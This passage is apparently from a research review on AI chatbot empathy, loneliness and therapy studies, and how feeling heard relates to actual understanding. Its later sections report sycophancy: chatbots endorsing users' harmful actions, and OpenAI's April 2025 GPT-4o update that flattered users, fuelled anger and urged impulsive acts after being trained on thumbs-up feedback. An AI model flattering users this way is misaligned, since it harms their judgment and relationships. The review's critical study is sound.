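The test against crisis volunteers was weaker than it sounds, because they are trained for telephone calls, in which they can ask questions and use their voice. In a supplementary comparison, readers found the volunteers' written replies no more compassionate than those of the selected participants.

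### Choosing a person and rating the AI higher

Unlike most of these experiments, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose the source of the replies they received. In three of its four studies, people imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Before each reply, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". The labels were always true. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in every study except the third, which reused both the human and the GPT-4 replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

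In the last study, each participant described six situations from their own life for which they would appreciate an empathetic reply, and chose a source for each reply. The researchers then obtained real replies to two of the situations, one for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen AI.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in feeling heard |
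|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Five student assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Five student assistants | 58% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected participants and crisis volunteers | 62% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | A different online participant for each person | 58% | 0.26 |

*Lead in points on a seven-point scale. The figure for Study 1 is for a broader score that also covers empathy and connection.*

People slightly preferred humans in every study. In Study 4, 48% of participants chose a human for most of their situations, 26% chose AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly. The AI's lead in that study was also small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

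The AI's lead over human writers was about three-quarters smaller in Study 3, which used stronger writers, than in Study 2. This suggests that the lead depends heavily on the quality of the human writers. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the AI replies in Study 3 came from an older model and half of the situations were happy ones.

Letting people choose makes the experiment more realistic but the ratings harder to compare. Participants rated AI replies only in situations where they had chosen AI, and they may have chosen it where they expected it to do well. In Study 3, 13 people never chose AI, so the average rating for its replies excludes the people least inclined to like them.

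The combined result that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox may arise because people expect less from an AI reply than they find in it. Their participants picked the human 57–62% of the time, but they chose before reading anything and rated the replies afterwards. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, readers chose after reading both replies and picked the AI, correctly labelled, 57–62% of the time.

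That explanation is incomplete, since participants in the first two studies made 20 choices each and had many chances to revise their expectations. They may also have wanted something from a human reply that the main ratings didn't capture. In the supplementary results, the AI did not reliably score higher than good human writers on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

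Replies that seemed more effortful made people feel more heard, and in Studies 2 and 3 this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones. But participants rated the AI replies as more effortful, by 0.78 points in Study 2. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. It's also possible that they were judging how much work the text seemed to have taken.

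### Changing how the chatbot behaves

A warm style had the broadest effect in experiments with live conversations. In the first of two Italian experiments by Telari and colleagues, which Dolan describes, people chatted for eight minutes with one of three versions of a chatbot. One version had instructions to be warm, empathetic and human-like, another had instructions to be factual and avoid emotional language, and the third used default settings. The warm version scored higher than the other two on almost every measure, including perceived empathy, closeness and satisfaction.

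The default version scored about the same as the factual one. This is some evidence against the idea that feedback training alone makes chatbots seem understanding, since this one apparently needed explicit instructions. Other models may well have warmer defaults.

The second experiment also varied whether the chatbot asked small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from an exercise for bringing strangers closer together. The warm style mattered more than the questions. Personal questions led people to disclose more, but this raised closeness only indirectly, by giving the chatbot more to respond to.

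The instructions for the warm version changed several things at once, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a friendly tone from the effect of responding to what the person said. Adding a warm version that ignores the details of each message, and a cool version that responds to them carefully, would separate the two. The finding that perceived responsiveness links disclosure to closeness doesn't settle the question, because the same people rated both responsiveness and closeness after the same chat. Bergner and colleagues' explanation of why supportive replies help after online harassment has the same weakness.

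Copying the user's style did not help in *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), where 162 people chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. One version kept a steady, friendly and moderately formal style. The other adjusted its style to match the function words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages. In conversations between people, similar use of these words tends to go with rapport.

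Users were less satisfied with the version that copied them and found it less personal. They also thought it adapted to them less, rating it 3.74 out of 5 for adaptiveness, compared with 4.14 for the steady version. The effect of copying on rapport was not statistically significant. Brandt and Wang suggest that frequent shifts in style made the chatbot seem incoherent, which would be a failure of coordination in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's terms.

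However, the copying barely worked. Averaged over the conversation, the two versions matched users' style about equally well, though the match declined over time in the steady version and held up better in the copying version. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against this method of copying, but little evidence about what would happen if a chatbot did come to write like its user.

Brandt and Wang also varied how much control people had over the chatbot's appearance. Some people designed an avatar by describing it in words, some picked one of seven ready-made animals, and others saw no avatar. Rapport was higher among those who designed an avatar than among those who picked one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5, a difference of half a standard deviation). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no avatar, so the ready-made animals may have lowered rapport, rather than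 creative control raising it as Brandt and Wang conclude. The experiment also tested seven outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, so any single positive result is less secure.

Giving the chatbot an invented life story looks more promising. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), Oh, Jung and colleagues had people discuss worries about work with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. After a preliminary chat about the person's main concern, the system generated five characters who had supposedly faced the same problem, and the person picked one to talk to. A computer science student worried about her prospects might get a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to break into AI research. A second group's chatbot had no character but made brief remarks such as "I've felt that too", and a third group's chatbot had no character and made no such remarks.

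Among the 170 people in the analysis, rapport was lowest with the plain chatbot, higher with the brief remarks and highest with the invented character. The character did best on items about a sense of connection and personal relevance. But only this group chose their partner from a list, and choosing may itself have increased their interest. The researchers also excluded 40 of the 210 people they recruited, some because their conversations went off topic. Excluding those people could distort the comparison if the chatbots differed in how well they kept people on topic.

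Rapport is an especially poor guide to understanding when the chatbot invents a character. The chatbot needs to identify the person's concern to write the story, but the shared experience that creates the bond never happened. The story could resemble the person's situation closely enough to move them and still come with advice that doesn't fit their situation.

### Were the human replies a fair comparison?

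Researchers controlled best for the skill of the human writers. GPT-4 still led when compared with crisis volunteers and selected participants, who were stronger writers than the ordinary participants. The student assistants in the first two choice studies provided a weaker comparison. Each wrote 40 replies, so some may have been bored or rushed by the end. The last choice study largely avoids that problem because each writer answered only one participant.

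Differences in length and writing time are a particular concern in medical comparisons. Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with answers that doctors had posted on a Reddit forum. According to Wenger and colleagues, health professionals who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases. But Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's answers were also much longer. The doctors presumably had limited time, and a short answer may seem less caring even if it is just as accurate.

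Only Yin and colleagues report matching the lengths of human and AI replies, so their study offers the most convincing evidence that Bing Chat's wording, and not just the length of its replies, made people feel heard. In the other comparisons, length could explain some of the AI's advantage, especially since people often favor longer replies in preference data.

All the human–AI comparisons used single written replies, which probably puts the human writers at a disadvantage. Shaikh and colleagues found that human supporters asked follow-up questions much more often than GPT-3.5 did. In a single reply, a writer who asks a question can't use the answer and has less space for comfort. The Italian, mimicry and persona experiments used live conversations, but each lasted only one session and none included a human partner.

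No study controlled for participants taking part for money or course credit. Yin and colleagues and the last study by Wenger and colleagues used real situations, but people described them because researchers had asked, when they might otherwise have told a friend or nobody. Someone who chooses to turn to a chatbot is already willing to talk to an AI, so an AI label may put them off less. They may also be more upset and have more to lose if they are misunderstood.

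### Is the label effect a bias?

An AI label makes people feel less heard even when the words stay the same. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave all participants AI-written replies and randomly attributed them to a human or an AI. According to Wenger and colleagues, participants found the supposedly human replies more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

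One interpretation is that people are prejudiced against AI and undervalue good replies. The accuracy ratings in the Bing Chat experiment support this. The AI label lowered them by 0.32 points, even though whether a reply accurately summarises what someone said depends only on the text.

Attitudes to Bing Chat seem to support the same conclusion. The reanalysis implies that the label lowered ratings of feeling heard by about 0.9 points among people with a neutral attitude, but by almost nothing among those who rated their attitude +2 on a scale from −3 to 3. However, in the dataset, the attitude question comes after the ratings of the reply. If people answered in that order, liking a reply they believed was Bing Chat's could have improved their attitude to Bing Chat. This would create the same pattern even if their earlier attitudes had no effect.

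The other interpretation is that who is listening is part of what it means to feel heard. Feeling heard includes feeling valued, and people may reasonably doubt that a program values them. A get-well card means less to a patient who learns that office software sends one to everybody, even though the message hasn't changed, and few people would call that reaction prejudice against software.

If this interpretation is right, the label should lower ratings of the relationship most and ratings of the text least. This happened with Bing Chat, where the label lowered ratings of connection nearly three times as much as ratings of accuracy. The reply's actual author, by contrast, affected all four ratings about equally.

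*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* fits this interpretation less well. Labeling advice with an AI as an author lowered its empathy ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, even when the label also named a human. If readers mainly wanted a person to be paying attention, having one involved should have helped. They may have suspected that the human had left most of the work to the AI, or they may have disliked any use of AI.

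The effect may also be weaker in longer exchanges. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Talking at length may help no matter who is listening, or people may stop thinking about the label once the conversation is under way.

The fall in accuracy ratings looks like bias, but the much larger fall in connection is hard to dismiss as a mistake. Feedback training probably can't reduce either fall much, because raters usually compare two model-written replies. A chatbot can learn from their choices which words people prefer from an AI, but not how much better the same words would feel from a person.

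A more direct test would give everyone the same AI-written reply and truthfully tell each person one of three things: that no human had seen their message, that someone had read it but had no part in the reply, or that someone had read it and chosen this reply for them. If people felt more heard even when someone had only read their message, human attention would be part of what they were missing. If they felt more heard only when someone had chosen the reply, they would seem to want that attention to shape the response. If neither made a difference, a general dislike of AI would be the more likely explanation.

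## Studies that check ratings against accuracy and benefit

Most of the experiments on replies and labels measured only how heard people felt. Other studies also checked whether the listener or chatbot had understood people correctly or helped them. The best-developed method for measuring accuracy comes from research on conversations between people.

### Scoring a listener's guesses

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues devised a way to measure *empathic accuracy*, which is how well a listener infers what someone is thinking and feeling at particular moments. In *Naturalistic Social Cognition* (1990), they left pairs of strangers alone in a waiting room and filmed them with a hidden camera. After explaining the filming and asking for consent, the researchers had each person watch the tape alone, stop it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and write it down.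 Each person then watched the tape again, with pauses where their partner had stopped it, and guessed what the partner had written. Judges gave a guess 2 points if its content was essentially the same as the partner's entry, 1 if it was similar, and 0 if it was different.

empathic accuracy = 100 × points earned / (2 × number of guesses)

Suppose a friend listens to the woman who hung up on her sister. The woman writes down that she was ashamed, wanted to ring back, and wondered whether her mother had heard about the fight. The friend guesses that she felt awkward about hanging up (1 point), that she wanted to ring back (2 points), and that she was cross about the birthday (0 points). The friend gets 3 of 6 possible points, or 50 out of 100. That would be a very good score, since strangers tend to score around 20 in such studies and close friends around 30.

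The method can capture feelings that a fixed list of emotions would miss, because the entries are in the speaker's own words. Its main weakness is that speakers may misremember what they were thinking or leave out what embarrasses them. With this method too, guesses can earn points just by being typical. Scoring the same guesses against randomly chosen entries from other speakers would show how many points they earn this way.

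Ickes's method tests the listener, whereas Collins, Minson and colleagues (2024), in *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation*, tested whether speakers can tell how well someone is listening. They paired people up to talk and told some of them to listen closely, and others to let their attention wander or to split it with another task. Even without such instructions, people's minds wandered about a quarter of the time. Speakers struggled to tell attentive listeners from inattentive ones and usually overestimated how much their partners had listened. Outside observers did little better, apparently because attentive and inattentive listeners behave much alike.

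Between people, too, feeling heard is weak evidence of what the listener took in. People can nod, say "mm" and repeat someone's last phrase without listening closely, and the chatbot ELIZA could do a version of the last in 1966. Even a friend who listens closely to every word can misread an emotion, for example by deciding that a woman is angry when she isn't.

### PAIR: emotion estimates and felt understanding

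Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, collected both kinds of measurement from people using a chatbot in daily life. For 14 days, 19 American adults aged 18 to 33 told a companion running on Claude Opus 4.8 about events as they happened. They completed 1,093 sessions, most under three minutes long. After each account, the system estimated how pleasant the person's feelings were, how worked up they were (*arousal*), and how much in control they felt. Participants rated themselves on the same nine-point scales before they saw any reply, so the conversation could not have changed these ratings.

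| What the system estimated | Average error, in points | Correlation with self-rating | Correct about high or low | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 1.20 | .68 | 78% | 52% |
| Sense of control | 1.30 | .54 | 72% | 50% |
| Arousal | 1.65 | .24 | 62% | 55% |

The system judged fairly well whether an experience was good or bad. A simpler method based on word lists was off by 1.68 points for pleasantness, and the same model without instructions for analysing emotions was off by 1.33. The system was barely better than chance at judging arousal. It worked only from text, even when people spoke, so it couldn't use tone of voice. Eight participants said it misjudged how strongly they felt, including one who said it took her emotions as "way too extreme".

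After each conversation, participants rated how well the companion had understood them, and the average was 5.45 out of 7. There was little sign that people felt better understood when the estimates were closer. For pleasantness, the 95% interval for the correlation between estimation error and rating ran from −.17 to .15, so any such tendency was weak at best. For the other two scales, the intervals leaned toward higher ratings with larger errors.

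The study can't show that feeling understood has nothing to do with being understood. The participants never saw the estimates. They rated a conversation in which the companion asked questions and could recover from a poor first guess. The numbers also omit most of what people want understood. "Unpleasant and agitated" describes a woman who is furious with her sister about as well as one who is ashamed of hanging up on her. The ratings also varied fairly little, which makes any correlation with them harder to detect. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, Bing Chat's emotion estimates, which were slightly better than people's, were likewise separate from the replies that participants read.

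The interviews help explain what the ratings reflected. Fourteen of the 19 participants valued the companion's clarifying and follow-up questions, and people tended to feel understood when it found out what had happened and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. One participant felt that it had a good grasp after "going back and forth three, four times", while another found its questions off the mark.

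In the preference data, by contrast, Chatbot Arena voters slightly disfavored replies that ended with a follow-up question, and raters of one older dataset preferred direct advice to clarifying questions. The results may differ because a question looks like a delay to someone comparing two replies, whereas PAIR's users rated the whole conversation, after a good question had proved useful. If so, feedback on single replies undervalues asking questions, which helps with both perceived and actual understanding. But this explanation is a guess based on interviews with a small group.

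One participant valued the companion for identifying "what was responsible" for an emotion she couldn't name. The companion may have been right, but this was the kind of claim she was least able to check, because she had no explanation of her own to compare it with.

Low ratings were more informative. When someone rated understanding at 4 or below, the system asked for a correction, and people corrected facts about their situation, things it had misremembered, and the kind of support they wanted. These were actual failures of understanding that users could see. Nine participants said that some corrections had no lasting effect, or that they had given up making them. Over the two weeks, neither the understanding ratings nor the errors for pleasantness changed reliably, although people found the companion slightly more helpful.

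Ickes's scoring would give a better test than numerical estimates. Participants would write down what was on their minds before the chatbot answered, and judges would compare those notes with the interpretation in its replies. The method could be used with chatbots, and its main drawback is the time it takes to read all the notes.

### Two kinds of benefit

Whether a chatbot helped depends partly on how the user feels. A user who feels comforted after a conversation has been comforted, and cannot be wrong about it. Willingness to confide is similar, since part of feeling understood by someone is being ready to tell them more. Feeling understood may therefore be part of these benefits, so a correlation between the two is unsurprising.

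Other benefits depend on things outside the conversation, such as whether the woman has made up with her sister or whether a belief about who started the fight is right. Feeling understood can accompany these outcomes, and may even help bring them about, but it is not the same thing, so a user's ratings can't replace checking the outcomes themselves.

Reducing loneliness can mean a change in feeling, such as feeling less alone for an hour, or a change in circumstances, such as having people to turn to next month. Confiding can also have drawbacks, because some of PAIR's users told it things they would hesitate to tell anyone else, and the transcripts were stored.

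### Chatbots and loneliness

The most favourable evidence on comfort comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). Its experiments measured loneliness on a 100-point scale, using items such as "I feel left out", before and after 15 minutes of an activity.

In the first of these experiments, run in 2023, people's loneliness fell by 6.8 points after they chatted with a companion built on GPT-3 and by 7.1 points after they chatted with another participant. It fell by 3.1 points among people who used YouTube, which could have been chance, and rose by 4.9 among people who sat doing nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, though that person was a stranger recruited online. Each group had only 37 to 58 people. Those who talked to the chatbot also ended up less lonely than they had expected, which fits the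 suggestion that people prefer human replies partly because they expect too little from AI ones.

In a 2024 study, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week, while another 362 only recorded how lonely they felt. The companion group's average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. On every day, the companion group was less lonely after chatting than the comparison group, though on three of the seven days the difference could have been due to chance.

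The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Over the week, chatbot users averaged 36.6 on loneliness before their chats, while people who never used the chatbot averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups. Daily relief is still worth something to a lonely person, but these results don't show that the chatbot made people less lonely in general, and a week is a short time to look for such an effect.

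A third experiment compared three chatbots, all running on GPT-4, with 1,381 people.

| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Felt heard | Perceived performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| General assistant without emotional replies | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Assistant for grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion only | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

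*Average scores out of 100.*

Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so this is good evidence that the companion relieved loneliness more than the others did. It is less clear which of its qualities was responsible, because the chatbots differed in several ways at once. The companion was called Jessie and was instructed to be caring and friendly. The general assistant was instructed to be formal and brief and to avoid anything personal, and its messages carried a notice that an AI system had generated them. To test whether accuracy matters, the experiment would have needed a companion that was just as friendly but misread what people said.

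### What a mediation analysis can show

De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the companion's advantage to feeling heard. They used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much more heard people felt with the companion than with the general assistant, which was 70.6 − 24.9, or about 45.8 points before rounding. The other number, b, is how much further loneliness fell for each extra point of feeling heard, among people who used the same chatbot and thought it performed equally well. The paper's result implies a value of about 0.133:

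45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. Feeling heard therefore appears to explain nearly all of the 6.6-point difference.

Random assignment makes a trustworthy but not b, because nobody assigned people to feel more or less heard by the same chatbot. The number b only shows that people who felt more heard also reported more relief, which could happen for several reasons. People whose mood improved may have judged the conversation more favorably as a result, since they answered the questions about feeling heard after the chat, when any relief had already occurred. An enjoyable conversation may also have both improved people's mood and raised their ratings on every question. The scales also overlap somewhat, since someone who no longer feels left out has a reason to say that they were heard.

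Even if feeling heard had no effect and loneliness fell only because people enjoyed chatting, b could still be 0.133, and the multiplication would still give 6.1 points. The people who enjoyed chatting most would report both the most relief and the highest ratings for feeling heard. The paper's confidence interval for the indirect effect (2.4 points either way) accounts for sampling error but not for this confounding. Adjusting for perceived performance addresses only one alternative explanation.

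Disclosure and perceived support can also be correlated because something outside the conversation affects both. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people who believed a chatbot was human told it more and found it more supportive. Disclosure and perceived support would be correlated across all participants even if neither influenced the other.

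PAIR has the same problem, with less to offset it. Mood improved more in sessions where people felt better understood, but the correlation was only .13, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Mood fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions where people corrected the companion and rose by 0.56 in the others. Being misunderstood may have upset people, or those having a bad day may have been more likely to find fault with the companion's replies. Mood improved most in sessions that began with a low mood, as it would if bad moods passed on their own, and there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

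Experiments can come closer by changing less at a time, and *Managing Anger* (2026) is a useful model. In that study, 1,208 people recalled something at work that had made them angry, then received help in seeing it differently, either with or without validation of their feelings. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of validating words much better than comparing Jessie with a terse assistant does. However, the experiment still varies the words rather than the feeling of being understood, and validating words could calm people in another way, such as by making them readier to consider the advice.

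The "thinking" notes tested by Cox and colleagues suggest another approach, because they raised scores for understanding or emotional responsiveness while the prompt that generated the advice stayed the same. If such a note also reduced anger or loneliness, the impression of understanding or responsiveness would be the most likely cause, though the researchers would have to rule out demand effects.

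### Therapy chatbots and symptoms

Trials of therapy chatbots use a more demanding measure than relief after a chat. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot its developers had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The trial enrolled 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

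Among participants with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points for those using Therabot and by 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating problems also improved more with Therabot. Users rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

The Therabot study is the best evidence that a chatbot people feel allied with can also benefit them over several weeks. Both alliance and symptoms are self-reported, but the questions about sleep, appetite and concentration don't mention the chatbot, so fondness for Therabot should affect those answers less than it would affect a rating of the conversation.

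The trial can't show that the alliance produced the improvement. People on a waiting list have no therapist to rate, so the researchers had no alliance scores to compare across the groups. Recovery may itself have led users to rate Therabot more highly. The chatbot also taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which may help someone who feels no bond with it. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because it gives people neither attention nor anything to do.

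An earlier trial of Woebot, a chatbot with largely scripted replies, used a stricter comparison but didn't measure alliance. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) had 70 students either use Woebot for two weeks or read an e-book about depression. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, and anxiety fell in both groups. A trial that gave everyone the same exercises, delivered by an attentive or a perfunctory chatbot, would measure the effect of feeling understood better than either of these did.

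### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, every day. The researchers assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

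People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for both loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all versions, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study.

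The finding about heavy use gets the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence of cause among these findings because the researchers chose what people talked about, not how long they talked. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, as Replika users' reviews describing their own loneliness suggest. People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached also tended to be lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to depend on it more, though trust and dependence could each increase the other.

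De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt better a few minutes after a chat, compared with people who had done something else or nothing. The MIT and OpenAI trial doesn't really conflict with this. It followed people for a month and had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Both sets of results are consistent with a chat comforting someone each evening without making her any better connected to other people.

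### Agreement and the wish to make up

The woman who hung up on her sister wants something that comfort can't give her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts like hers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. *Science* published the research in March 2026. It involved more than 2,400 participants in total, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

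The researchers first compared chatbots' answers with people's verdicts on Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The chatbots affirmed the posters' actions more often than people did, including some that were plainly harmful. "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong," Cheng told Stanford University (2026).

They then ran experiments in which people received advice from either a sycophantic chatbot or one more willing to disagree. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute, and others discussed a real one of their own. Those who got the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

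The woman, for example, would come away pleased with the chatbot but less likely to ring her sister. The version that made people less willing to make up also got higher ratings, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen it.

Some of the participants may well have been in the right, and not every relationship is worth repairing. But participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the two groups should have had equally good cases on average, and the extra conviction came from the advice rather than the merits of their cases. The experiments also measured only intentions. They did not check whether people apologised, or how the other person responded if they did.

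Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the replies and found that the sycophantic ones were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This is a plausible mechanism, since it is easier to stay angry with someone when nothing prompts you to consider their side. But the comparison was exploratory, and the two chatbots differed in other ways that could have had the same effect.

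People's higher trust in the flattering chatbot suggests that they didn't hold the flattery against it, but they may still have noticed it. People often know that a loyal friend is taking their side and find her opinion reassuring anyway. Noticing flattery may also do little to reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found, as its title states, that labels changed how people saw such a chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

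The experiments also don't show whether users liked the responses partly because they felt understood. Ratings of trust, quality and the wish to return are close to measures of general approval, and people may approve of advice because it suits them. The findings are strong evidence that endorsing users can please them while hindering the repair of a relationship. A warm reply that withheld endorsement might not have this effect.

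### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

Hall and Hart (2026) compared agreement with challenge in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026) describes in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, how 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

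People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort.

The learning was self-reported, and people can feel wiser after an argument without being better informed. The length and depth of the messages are better evidence, since people weren't rating anything when they wrote them, but they may also have written more because they had to defend themselves against a chatbot that kept objecting. Lee points out that the experiment didn't measure whether anyone later made a better decision. Each person also had only one conversation, and people could come to trust a chatbot more over several months even if it irritated them on the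 first day.

The chatbot with no special instructions resembled the affirming one in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how deeply they engaged with the problem. In the Italian experiment by Telari and colleagues, by contrast, the default chatbot did no better than a deliberately factual one and much worse than a warm one. But the two studies varied different things. A default chatbot can be fairly cool in tone and still agree with whatever the user thinks, so it could seem ordinary next to a warm chatbot and agreeable next to a challenging one. The two experiments may also have used different models.

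Lee blames the default chatbot's agreeableness on training that rewards answers people like. The training experiments make that plausible, since rewarding a model according to simulated users' moods made it endorse people more readily when enough of those users wanted validation. But Hall and Hart had no version of the chatbot from before its feedback training, so their results can't show where its agreeableness came from.

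## Evidence from chatbots in public use

More evidence is available for one update to ChatGPT because OpenAI has described what it changed in training, what its tests showed and why it released the model anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Within days, its replies were flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

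OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

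OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that an agreeing reply scores 0.6 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.9 higher on the thumbs signal, and that the thumbs signal makes up a fraction w of the total. Then

agreeing reply's lead = 0.9w − 0.6(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.6

The candid reply scores 0.15 higher than the agreeing reply at w = 0.3 and 0.15 lower at w = 0.5. When w is above 0.4, training makes agreement more common, and strong training can produce a large change in behaviour from a small difference in score.

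OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users' reactions. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

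The in-house experts who had spent time talking to the model were less sure. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it had seen enough to reverse that decision. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

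The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Training had favoured replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups, so a chatbot that had learned to flatter would pass. The experts' vague complaint was more useful, presumably because the chatbot hadn't been trained to please them.

The episode doesn't establish that the thumbs signal caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things together and gave no figures for how much each affected sycophancy. OpenAI also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. It's unclear how new the thumbs signal was, since the first account describes thumbs feedback as an established part of training and the second calls the April signal an addition. Training the same model with and without that signal, then comparing how often each version endorses users' mistakes,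 would show whether the signal caused the flattery. Users in the A/B test may also have liked the new version for some reason other than feeling understood.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, and removed it from ChatGPT in February.

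Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Most posts (59%) fit none of the study's ten codes. These figures describe the protest, not ChatGPT's users in general, because the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts and people posting under a protest hashtag are writing for an audience.

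Some of the anger had little to do with how the model replied. Lai found many complaints about losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by main topic. Organising the campaign accounted for 11% of posts, and users' rights and the governance of AI for 10%. A combined 30% were about either people's experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI and its response.

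When people did describe the replies, they often did not distinguish between different qualities. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who wrote, "The warmth and understanding I felt from the previous AI changed my daily life." This user may have missed a kind tone, a better grasp of what they meant, or both.

The people protesting in August were mourning versions of GPT-4o other than the sycophantic update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. Feedback training may well have shaped those versions too, but the April episode isn't evidence that it did.

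In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026), of the company Keido Labs, tested whether the newer models were less empathic. They sent GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 scenarios, including grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for a friend, and had an automated judge score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

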